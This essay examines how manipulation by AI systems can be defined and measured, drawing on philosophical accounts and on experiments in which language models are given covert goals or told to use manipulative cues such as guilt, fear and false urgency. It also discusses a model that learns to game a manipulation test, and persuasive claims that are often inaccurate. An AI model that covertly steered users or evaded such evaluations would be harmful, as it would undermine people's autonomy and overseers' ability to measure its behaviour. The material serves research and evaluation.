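Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, gives a similar example. Alice spends an evening scrolling through a social media site, sees photos of her friends at parties, and becomes dissatisfied with her own evenings at home. The site then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two, one for her friend Brandon. The site's algorithm has learnt that users like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos. In a second version, there is no advertisement, but Brandon happens to invite her to the concert at the same moment. Her state of mind is equally bad for making decisions, but Brandon isn't manipulating her, because he doesn't know about it.

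The obvious difference is that Brandon does not intend to exploit her mood, but Graff doubts that we can find such an intention on the site's side either. Most philosophers who accept that groups have intentions trace them to individuals, and companies control their public statements too carefully for those to be good evidence of what they intend. Individual employees may also have been unable to foresee the harm, even if the company as a whole could have. Saying that the algorithm itself has intentions is too controversial.

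This is a good description of a company where nobody looks at the results. But suppose a manager at the photo-sharing app reads the table, sees that the message about worried friends does best, and leaves it running without checking whether it is true. She is now reckless in Baron's sense. Even if nobody was manipulating the users before, she is manipulating them now, although the program sends the same message. What someone knows often changes how we describe what they do. A shopkeeper who sells a faulty ladder does something different once he knows about the fault.

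### Five answers about machines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes five possible answers to the question of whether a system without clear intentions can manipulate. The table applies them to the program, Brandon and Joan.

| What manipulation requires | The program's message | Brandon's invitation | Joan's presents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intention or state of mind | manipulation | manipulation, if it is enough that it spoils Alice's decision | manipulation |
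| An intention | not manipulation | not manipulation | only if unconscious intentions count |
| An intention in the full sense, though machines can manipulate in a looser one | manipulation in the looser sense | not manipulation | only if unconscious intentions count |
| Indifference to whether the influence reveals reasons | manipulation | probably not manipulation | probably manipulation |
| For machines, a designer who took too little care | manipulation, if the designers were careless | doesn't apply | doesn't apply |

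According to the encyclopedia, many people are likely to dislike the first two answers. The first, in its simplest form, implies that Brandon is a manipulator. The second avoids that conclusion, but it implies that nobody has manipulated the app's users, however bad the message makes them feel.

The encyclopedia cites Jessica Pepp and her colleagues for the third answer, but their proposal, as Graff quotes it, applies the same condition to people, animals, institutions and machines. They say that behaviour manipulates a target only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence such targets in that way. The program sends the third message because that message brings users back, so it meets the condition. Brandon doesn't meet it, because he would have sent his invitation whatever mood Alice was in.

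In the Cardiff University blog post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and her colleagues call this an "intention-free" view and explain why it needs such a condition. They describe someone whose influence floods Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This bypasses his rational decision-making, but they don't think the person has manipulated him.

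Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction, but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a complex learning system produced a particular result. That is a problem for Alice's feed, though not for a simple system of three notifications and a table. An experiment might help with the feed. Carroll and colleagues discuss a test by Zachary Kenton and others, which identifies agents by whether they would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. Someone with access to the feed could simulate users who stop clicking on concert tickets after party photos, and see whether the algorithm stops combining the two. Outsiders usually can't do this because companies keep their systems private.

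A more basic limitation is that Pepp and her colleagues give only a necessary condition for manipulation. A clear diagram that stays in a textbook for decades because it helps students understand meets the condition, but it doesn't manipulate them. The condition is close to the definition of steering above, so it separates steering from accidental influence, but some further feature has to separate manipulation from teaching.

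#### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's account, a manipulator is indifferent to whether his method shows the target any reasons, and would have chosen the same method even if it had shown none. But the definition in *(Online) Manipulation* also requires him to aim at some effect on the target.

The program seems completely indifferent, since its counts contain nothing about reasons. The requirement of an aim is harder to apply, because a program may not have one. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024) recommends looking at influence that is non-accidental, whether or not anyone intends it. Klenk says that a video site's recommender "wants" you to spend more time there only metaphorically, but that a functional explanation of what the system optimises supports the metaphor.

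We can also understand a program's indifference functionally, by asking whether its method would change if that method stopped revealing reasons. This test can distinguish the program that orders maths exercises from the one that sends notifications, even though no program cares about anything. If the maths program selects exercises by how well students later solve new problems, it will tend to drop exercises that don't help them understand. The notification program would keep its message even if nobody's friends had noticed anything. A company could make the notification program more like the maths program by counting only the visits that users later say were worth it.

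Klenk originally used the word "careless" but later replaced it with "indifferent" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" suggested lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan in great detail. He accepts that his definition includes many parents of small children and many people who design nudges. They may care deeply about whether the target has good reasons, but they don't choose their methods to reveal those reasons. He doesn't regard this as an objection, because he uses "manipulation" without implying blame and suspects that such influence is often permissible. Readers who hear the word as an accusation will find it harder to accept that the definition includes these people.

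#### Carelessness and negligence

The fifth answer is that the program manipulates its users if its designers took too little care to prevent guilt trips, even if they did not want it to send them. The designers in the example seem clearly careless, since nobody read the messages. But under this answer, whether a program manipulates its users depends on the conduct of people those users never meet. Two identical programs could send identical messages, and only one would be manipulating its users, because the designers of the other had tested it properly and been unlucky.

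Graff also focuses on carelessness but deliberately leaves open whether to call it manipulation. On his account, an online influence is presumptively wrong if it predictably puts somebody's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained from it. He compares this to negligence. Autonomy here requires that people can act for good reasons and that those reasons fit with their wider commitments and plans. Alice's purchase may fail the second requirement if she had been staying at home to save money or finish a novel and the feed led her to forget that. The advantage of this approach is that someone complaining about the site doesn't have to prove what anyone there was thinking. They still have to show that the risk was predictable, which may be difficult for a single advertisement and easier for a feed that millions of people use.

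Another way to avoid the question of intent is to look at the target. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice, so technology can leave people manipulated even if nobody has acted manipulatively. This fits the complaint of someone who has come back to the app, since who planned what doesn't matter to her. But we need to know what counts as an injustice before we can say whether anyone's behaviour was manipulated.

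### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four aspects that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include, and explain what is difficult about each, but they don't offer a single definition. The notification program shows why some of these aspects can be present without the others.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions to its reward. If a path goes through the user's feelings, the system has an incentive to control them. The notification program has such a path, because worry about friends leads some users to open the app and each opening counts as a success. But a system may never discover a tactic that would increase its reward, and an untrained system could produce a manipulative message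 by chance. An incentive is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, though removing it may be the best way to prevent manipulation.

A system's incentives also depend on how far ahead its rewards extend. A single notification can't make anybody addicted, but a system rewarded for a whole year of use could gain by building a habit slowly. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2023 that several large platforms seemed to be considering longer-term measures of success, partly to reduce clickbait, and warned that the change could allow slower kinds of manipulation that would be harder to detect.

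Carroll and colleagues use *intent* to mean that a system's behaviour comes from something like planning how to achieve an objective, without claiming that the system has a mind. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a basic test based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The notification program could have sent either of two other messages, counts how many people open the app, has an estimate of 11% for the third message, and scores a success each time someone opens the app. It therefore arguably intends users to open the app. But it can't observe or foresee users' guilt, so it doesn't intend that. This is close to what Baron describes, having an aim while paying no attention to the means, except that a reckless person could have paid attention.

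Leaving intent out of the definition also has an awkward consequence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that does something covert and harmful once, while it is still trying things out. They think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too lax, since the system did it more or less by accident. By that reasoning, the first 1,000 people in the example who received the message about their friends were not manipulated. But they read the same words as the 97,000 who received it afterwards, and 110 of them came back for the same reason, so it would be strange to tell them that only the later group had been manipulated.

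*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Klenk gives an example that counts against this. Zaire, an online marketer and expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children, knows exactly why she is seeing the advertisements and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. She hasn't accepted the influence, and nobody has coerced her, since she faces no threat and still has all her options.

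*Harm*, like a threat, has to be judged by comparison, and it is hard to decide what to compare with. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms somebody if she would have been better off on balance without it. To apply this to a recommender, we need to know how the user would have changed without it, but the alternative could be a chronological feed, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all. People might also have become more extreme without the recommender, in which case a system that kept their views the same would also have changed the outcome.

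It may be better to ask users what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking works well for the notification program, because a user who says "less than an hour" gives the company a reason to leave her alone, but it works less well when the system changes what she would say.

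### Steering what people want

The advertisements Zaire sees may change whether she wants children, not just which brand of pram she chooses. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems, argues that influence on people's goals can't be divided in a principled way into good and bad kinds. He is concerned with plans to build AI systems that help people achieve their goals without manipulating them. These plans assume that people have goals for the system to serve, but people often don't know what they want in the long term. They work it out partly by talking to others, so even an honest adviser may change their goals.

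His argument about manipulation goes roughly as follows:

1. We say that somebody has manipulated Ahmed when we trace Ahmed's action back to that person's will and not to Ahmed's own.
2. This treats Ahmed's will as a starting point with no causes behind it.
3. In fact, his decisions and deepest desires have causes in his biology, his surroundings and what other people have told him.
4. The better someone can predict how Ahmed will respond to each of these, the less sense it makes to ask which decisions are really his own.
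5. A very capable AI system would be able to predict Ahmed well, so it couldn't rely on this idea to tell counsel from manipulation.

Byrnes adds that the two words partly express approval and disapproval. People who are good at changing what others want generally say they counsel or inspire people. Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* would have sold fewer copies with "manipulate" in the title instead of "influence". A system that had learnt to avoid "manipulation" might likewise keep shifting people's values and classify this as counsel. Byrnes presents his conclusion as his current guess and allows that there may be a good definition he hasn't found.

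The first step is open to doubt. One reader replied that manipulation by deception doesn't require a concept of free will. If an adviser tells you falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give you false beliefs, and you act on them in a way that suits him, we can say so without asking whether your will has causes. Several philosophers' definitions don't require the concept either. Renzo's, for instance, depends on whether the manipulator made the target respond less well to her reasons. A thermostat's response to temperature has causes and can still be accurate or faulty, and the same seems true of a person's response to reasons.

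But this reply helps most when there is a fact to get right or a reason the target already has. Another reader pointed out that if someone's preferences are unsettled, you can probably manipulate what she does while making her beliefs more accurate. The baby advertisements might do this to Zaire without saying anything false, including about what having a child is like.

#### Holding preferences fixed

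Another suggestion was to treat a person's preferences as constant and judge only how the adviser affects her plans. An honest adviser would then describe accurately how each plan is likely to turn out, and a manipulator would not. Max Harms, another researcher, draws a similar distinction between values and plans. He had proposed, as a stopgap, to penalise an AI system for changing people's values at all, compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even true information changes what people want. Harms answered that he meant only what people want for its own sake. If the system tells him that a shop is closed, he will change his plan to go there, but not his values. He also worries about a system that could warp his values by telling him a series of facts.

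This distinction works for the shop, and also for the buyer who misled a landowner about his building plans, because the landowner wanted a high price throughout. It doesn't help with the surgeon. At least 15 of her 100 patients would agree to the operation if told how many patients survive and refuse if told how many die, though both statements describe the risk accurately. These patients may not have a constant preference about a 10% risk of death, and if they do, their answers don't reveal it.

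Harms's stopgap would also rule out much of what people want from advice. When Claire was choosing between law school and philosophy, she wanted to find out what mattered to her. A friend who had studied both could have helped her with that, and would probably have changed her values a little in the process. Harms accepts this consequence, and says that his proposal discourages even benign conversations about the history of philosophy.

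Byrnes considers letting the system give information while having no preference about what the person ends up wanting, as a disinterested adviser would. But he thinks nobody can explain a difficult and surprising idea without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher notices where you are confused and changes her approach, which is steering by the definition above. What you come to believe then affects what you want. Some readers suggested allowing such steering only in certain ways, depending on the situation. That is how we treat human teachers, who may work hard to get students to understand an argument for vegetarianism but shouldn't mark them down for eating meat. But an equally patient teacher could be explaining a conspiracy theory he sincerely believes.

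#### Leaving the line to people

The most practical reply was that drawing the line requires judgement, which people can supply. On this view, the results would be imperfect by any standard, but we would like them well enough. Courts and parents already decide many cases without an exact definition, and the cluster view of manipulation implies that they have to.

Byrnes objects that the judgement can itself become a target. A system that pursued some outcome over many years could change what people regard as acceptable influence, with each generation of judges approving of slightly more. The reply seems convincing for a single notification, which people can judge by standards that the notification hasn't affected, but it is weaker for a system that talks to most of the judges every day.

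Byrnes notes that the judgement should ideally come before the influence, because somebody who has been successfully brainwashed will be happy about it afterwards. Asking users whether they approve of how they have changed has the same problem. But judging in advance isn't reliable either. A man with a deep prejudice might refuse to let a friend talk him out of it, and be grateful years later that the friend tried anyway. A student might refuse to let a cult change her, and be just as grateful once she has joined. The two give the same answers before and after, so we have to look at the methods the friend and the cult used, and at whether the prejudice and the cult's teachings are true. Zaire's case is harder because there may be no fact about whether she should want children, so we may be unable to judge the advertisements by whether they were right.

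## How tests of persuasive AI define their terms

Researchers who test AI systems have to decide what counts as persuasion or manipulation before they can report a number, even though people disagree about cases like Zaire's. Different definitions can produce very different numbers from the same conversations.

### Four schemes for sorting influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. In this scheme, which several later studies draw on, a chatbot's message is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts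 or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage how they make decisions.

This definition of manipulation requires neither intention nor concealment, so nobody has to settle whether a program can intend anything. But because it includes the words "likely to convince", it excludes a guilt trip so clumsy that it only annoys people, which most of us would call a failed attempt at manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between their two kinds of persuasion is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body.

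Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, likewise keep coercion and exploitation outside persuasion and divide persuasion in two, but they define manipulation as covert. They treat deception as manipulation that induces false beliefs, even if the system has no incentive to mislead anyone. Taken literally, this means a chatbot manipulates you if it gets a date wrong and you believe it. They acknowledge that ordinary definitions of deception require an intent to deceive, and reserve "strategic deception" for systems that mislead people selectively, when instructions or rewards favour it.

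*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI agents influence one another. It sorts influence into persuasion, deception and coercion, with no category for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as a system "covertly steering" a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that the system hides from the user.

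| Scheme | Persuasion | Manipulation | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | influence that the target can, in theory, resist | persuasion that exploits biases or misrepresents information | a kind of manipulation | separate from persuasion |
| Jones and Bergen | influence through the target's own thinking, which she can in principle resist | covert persuasion that exploits her vulnerabilities | a kind of manipulation | separate from persuasion |
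| Smith, Guo and colleagues | arguments, framings or social pressure, without lies or threats | no category | separate from persuasion | threatening and imposing costs |
| Smith, Rogers and colleagues | influence on attitudes or behaviour, which can work through reasons | covert steering toward a hidden objective | no separate category | no category |

Suppose a chatbot openly tells a user that she would be letting it down by cancelling her subscription. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably call this manipulation, because it plays on her guilt and gives her no evidence about the subscription. Smith, Guo and colleagues would presumably call it persuasion by social pressure. By Smith, Rogers and colleagues' definition it isn't manipulation, because the chatbot hides nothing. It doesn't fit well into Jones and Bergen's categories, because it is neither a transparent appeal to reason nor covert.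 Nagging raises the same difficulty for the theory that manipulation is hidden influence.

None of the four schemes has a category for seduction. They can count a seductive message as manipulation, but only if it is deceptive or exploits a weakness. A chatbot that honestly and openly made someone long for its company would be hard to classify.

The word "steering" does appear, with several meanings. Smith, Guo and colleagues use "steer" as the general verb for deliberate influence, so persuading, deceiving and coercing are all ways of steering. In the definition by Smith, Rogers and colleagues, steering is manipulation if it is covert and its objective is hidden. In the experiments described next, researchers steer a model by writing its instructions. A reader who sees "explicit steering" in a table of those results could easily mistake it for something the model did to people.

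### Manipulative cues and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing a person's decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, and tried to measure both manipulation itself and its effects.

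They hold that manipulation always causes *process harm*, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for herself. It causes *outcome harm* only if it changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her. They studied the process by measuring the model's *propensity* (how often it used manipulative techniques) and outcomes by measuring its *efficacy* (how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour).

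The experiments involved 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country, separate groups considered a question about public policy, finance or health. For example, British participants might say whether the police should use live facial recognition, divide an imaginary £1,000 between a safe and a risky fund, or choose between two invented sleep supplements. They gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100.

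About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges, and the model always had the covert goal of winning them over to one side. For half of this group, the researchers also instructed the model to use particular manipulative cues, which they call explicit steering. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

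Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The charities and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, encouraging people to doubt their sources of information, and encouraging them to doubt their own perceptions. The table compares the share of replies containing at least one cue with the effect on beliefs. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side to the model or the cards. "Strengthened" covers those who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining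 distance. The percentages for beliefs come from the study's published counts.

| | Cards | Model given only the goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue, public policy | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened, public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
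| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

#### Did more cues have more effect?

On public policy, telling the model to manipulate made cues more than three times as common but hardly changed the results. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy and that researchers should measure both.

That advice seems right, but the evidence doesn't show that cues are ineffective. The difference between 46% and 49% is compatible with anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of nearly ten. The study measured four outcomes in each of three domains, and in all twelve comparisons the model succeeded at least slightly more often when told to manipulate. Three of the differences were statistically significant, one in finance and two in health. The twelve comparisons aren't independent, since the same people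 contributed to several of them, but the consistent direction is hard to ignore. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how common they were in health, where the instruction to manipulate had the largest effect on whether people changed sides.

The researchers also checked which cues correlated with success. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources of information correlated with more. These results don't establish that guilt trips backfire, because a model may try guilt when the person is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

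#### What the numbers measure

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health when compared with the cards. But when told to manipulate, it strengthened the views of 59% of people in health and only 49% in finance. It looks better in finance because the finance cards strengthened the views of only 17%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. The model has to be compared with something, since people may change their minds anyway, but the result depends on the baseline, as it does with threats, and a different set of cards would have given a different efficacy.

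Comparison with the cards also can't separate manipulation from rational persuasion. People who talked to the model could ask questions and hear relevant arguments, and some will have changed their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Comparison with a model that argued for the same side openly and honestly would better isolate manipulation.

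The researchers also didn't check whether anyone's new view was bad for them. Someone the model talked into the safer fund counts towards efficacy just as someone it talked into the riskier one does. There is a good ethical reason for this, since researchers shouldn't cause real harm to find out how easily a model can cause it. But the outcome score measures change, and it is a proxy for harm only if we assume that a model that can produce harmless changes could also produce harmful ones.

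The results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. The researchers had combined people who talked to the model with people who only read cards, so the differences may show how people in each country respond to persuasion or to paid surveys, rather than to manipulation by AI.

#### How sure is the count?

Some of the cue definitions are looser than the definition of manipulation. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger, but an appeal to guilt only has to make someone feel she has acted badly. A chatbot's appeal to the Golden Rule could therefore count as a cue, even if it helped someone see a good reason. Plain lying isn't one of the eight cues, so a model that falsely told someone that facial recognition never makes mistakes might not be recorded as using any.

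The language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of mostly borderline cases it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who checked a small sample agreed with the model slightly more than chance, and even less with the non-expert raters. These disagreements make the exact rates doubtful, but are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 8.8% and 30.3%.

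The results also depend on whether replies or conversations are counted. These rates are percentages of replies, and each person received at least five. If cues appeared at random in five replies, a rate of 8.8% would mean that about 37% of conversations contained at least one cue, and a rate of 30.3% would mean about 84%. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. Even so, using the same transcripts, a company could report that its model rarely manipulates people while a critic reported that many of its users had encountered manipulation.

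A definition based on hidden objectives would change the result much more. The model had a covert goal in every conversation, so its manipulation rate could be close to 100% whether or not the researchers told it to manipulate. Many people apparently didn't notice the goal. They rated how balanced and objective the model's perspective on public policy was, and the average was 3.7 out of 5 when it had only the goal and 3.5 when it was also told to manipulate.

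Smith, Rogers and colleagues asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and the hidden incentives behind them, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than other people's did, as you would expect if the chatbot's influence depends largely on concealment. But their beliefs still moved about a fifth as far, so exposing the tactic didn't end its effect, as with Greenspan's agitated administrator.

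In interviews before the main experiment, people often recognised the chatbot's intentions without help, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler. This was sensible for testing a warning, but it means we can't learn much from the experiment about manipulation that works even when people recognise it.

### What a change of attitude leaves out

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion only by how far people's opinions moved, whether or not they were given good reasons, and so avoided having to define manipulation. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The persuasive effect was the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between people whom a model had tried to persuade and people who had no such conversation.

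The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

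The AI systems' claims were often wrong, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that such systems will persuade people rationally. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

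The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, and not what convinces people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became no more persuasive. That test was fairly weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

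#### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a similar measure to compare several AI models with people, including debaters and canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

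| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

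In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6p, so the effect extended beyond survey answers. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

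#### Persuasion or manipulation?

These scores show that AI can change people's minds through text, but not whether it did so by rational persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add something to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

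The first two explanations are compatible with rational persuasion, at least if the claims are true. The third fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation much better, because the system would be exploiting a mental shortcut. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the lead over the world's best debaters could come from reasoned argument or from manipulation.

People also seemed unable to tell which claims were false. The proportion of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were linked to changes of opinion about as closely as accurate ones. These people may have reasoned quite well from information they couldn't assess, even though they apparently fail the rough test for rational persuasion, that a much worse argument should convince someone less. A false statistic supports a conclusion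 as well as a true one if you have no reason to doubt it, and few people can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

People's reports of a conversation don't settle which tactics an AI used either. In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve. People rated it higher than the canvassers for this, but also for making them anticipate regret and for getting them to agree to more and more. The AI may have used those tactics, or people who had just given away their money may have felt that their partner had been good at everything.

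Attitude changes that involve little careful thought tend to fade sooner, yet 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. Because so little of either effect remained, this is only weak evidence against the idea that the AI relied especially on superficial influence.

### One hundred conversations, four rates

An invented example shows how much can depend on the definition. An insurer instructs its chatbot to recommend the company's own policies, and the chatbot talks to 100 people about travel insurance. A researcher reads every transcript and finds out what each customer bought. She counts influence as hidden if the chatbot conceals its instructions, as trickery if it lies or exaggerates, and as pressure if it keeps asking after the customer has said no. She counts an outcome as harmful if the customer gets worse cover or pays more than they otherwise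 would have.

| What the chatbot does | Conversations | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States its instructions and gives accurate reasons | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Conceals its instructions but gives accurate reasons | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Conceals its instructions and lies about a rival policy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| States its instructions but exaggerates the risk of lost luggage | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
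| States its instructions and keeps asking | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Conceals its instructions and keeps asking | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **Manipulation rate** | **100** | **43%** | **15%** | **20%** | **12%** |

Using different definitions, the insurer could announce that its chatbot manipulates 12% of customers and a consumer group could answer that the figure is 43%, without either misreading a transcript. The rate would be 63% if the researcher counted every case that met at least one of the four definitions, and zero if she counted only cases that met all four.

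The harmful-outcome rate includes some customers whom the other rates exclude. Three customers did badly although the chatbot had been open and accurate, perhaps because they forgot to mention an illness that the policy didn't cover. El-Sayed and colleagues make the same point with the example of someone who is rationally persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and doesn't know that the child is allergic to it. The rate also excludes some customers whom the others include. None of the eight customers who met both concealment and pressure came to harm, because they either refused or happened to buy a suitable policy.

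Researchers can apply the same definition differently. Customers who believed the exaggeration about luggage didn't know what was really influencing them, so another researcher might count those five conversations as hidden influence too. That would raise the rate from 43% to 48%.

### When a working definition is good enough

A researcher could reasonably reply that she only needs a clear rule for manipulation that she can apply to every model in the same way. If one model breaks the rule in 9% of its replies and another in 30%, the difference is informative even if philosophers would define manipulation differently. Jones and Bergen defend the broad use of "persuasion" on similar grounds. People and AI systems told to change someone's mind will probably mix rational and manipulative methods, so it helps to have a word for the mixture before trying to separate its parts.

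This reply is convincing when the models differ mainly in how often they do the same things. In Akbulut and colleagues' comparison, for example, adding an instruction to use certain cues made those cues much more common, and a slightly different definition of a guilt trip would hardly reverse that. The reply also works when a company wants to know whether an update has made a particular problem worse. A judge that misses a third of all false promises can still detect an increase, as long as it misses about a third both before and after the update.

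The reply fails when the models use different tactics. Suppose the insurer updates its chatbot so that it always states its instructions, but it now keeps asking in 50 conversations out of 100. Hidden influence falls from 43% to zero, and pressure rises from 20% to 50%. The update is an improvement under the definition that counts hidden influence, but much worse under the one that counts pressure. The insurer can't choose a version just by applying either definition consistently, because it first has to decide how much it minds each tactic.

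Comparing separate studies is even riskier. De Freitas and colleagues looked only at how five companion apps responded to goodbyes, and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of replies. Akbulut and colleagues found 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal, but they used a different list of tactics and didn't test companionship or romance. The two figures therefore don't show that the apps are four times as manipulative as Gemini.

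A working definition also gives little support to claims about how much a model manipulates people in absolute terms. It can be true on almost any view of manipulation that Model A uses these eight cues more often than Model B. But the claim that Model A is safe because it manipulates people in only 2% of its replies requires a definition that includes whatever makes manipulation dangerous. Any threshold that a company sets for releasing a model requires the same kind of definition.

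The definition matters most when developers train models to score well on the test. A model that learns to avoid the eight cues may become more honest, or it may learn to influence people in ways that aren't on the list. The paltering property buyers used none of the eight cues, so they would get a perfect score for propensity, although they misled most of the sellers who questioned them.

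## Where law and company policy draw the lines

A court might find fault with the property buyers who misled sellers with true statements, even if their statements passed a test for manipulative cues. In *Dimmock v Hallett*, an English case of 1866, a seller told buyers that farms on an estate had tenants, but not that the tenants had given notice to leave. The court treated this half-truth as a misrepresentation.

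Judges in such cases don't need a definition of manipulation because they have separate rules for threats, abuses of trust and false statements, each with its own conditions and remedies. These legal categories are more precise than everyday terms, but someone who gives in to an influence that fits none of them may have no remedy.

### Duress, undue influence and fraud

Duress is illegitimate pressure that leads somebody to make a contract. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), Armstrong, a company's former chairman, had threatened to have its managing director, Barton, killed unless Barton signed an agreement to buy him out. Barton also had business reasons for signing. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, released him from the agreement because the threats were one of his reasons, even if he might have signed without them. This matches Nozick's sixth condition for coercion.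 When someone's business is threatened, English courts also consider whether that person had a practicable alternative, which is similar to Wertheimer's test.

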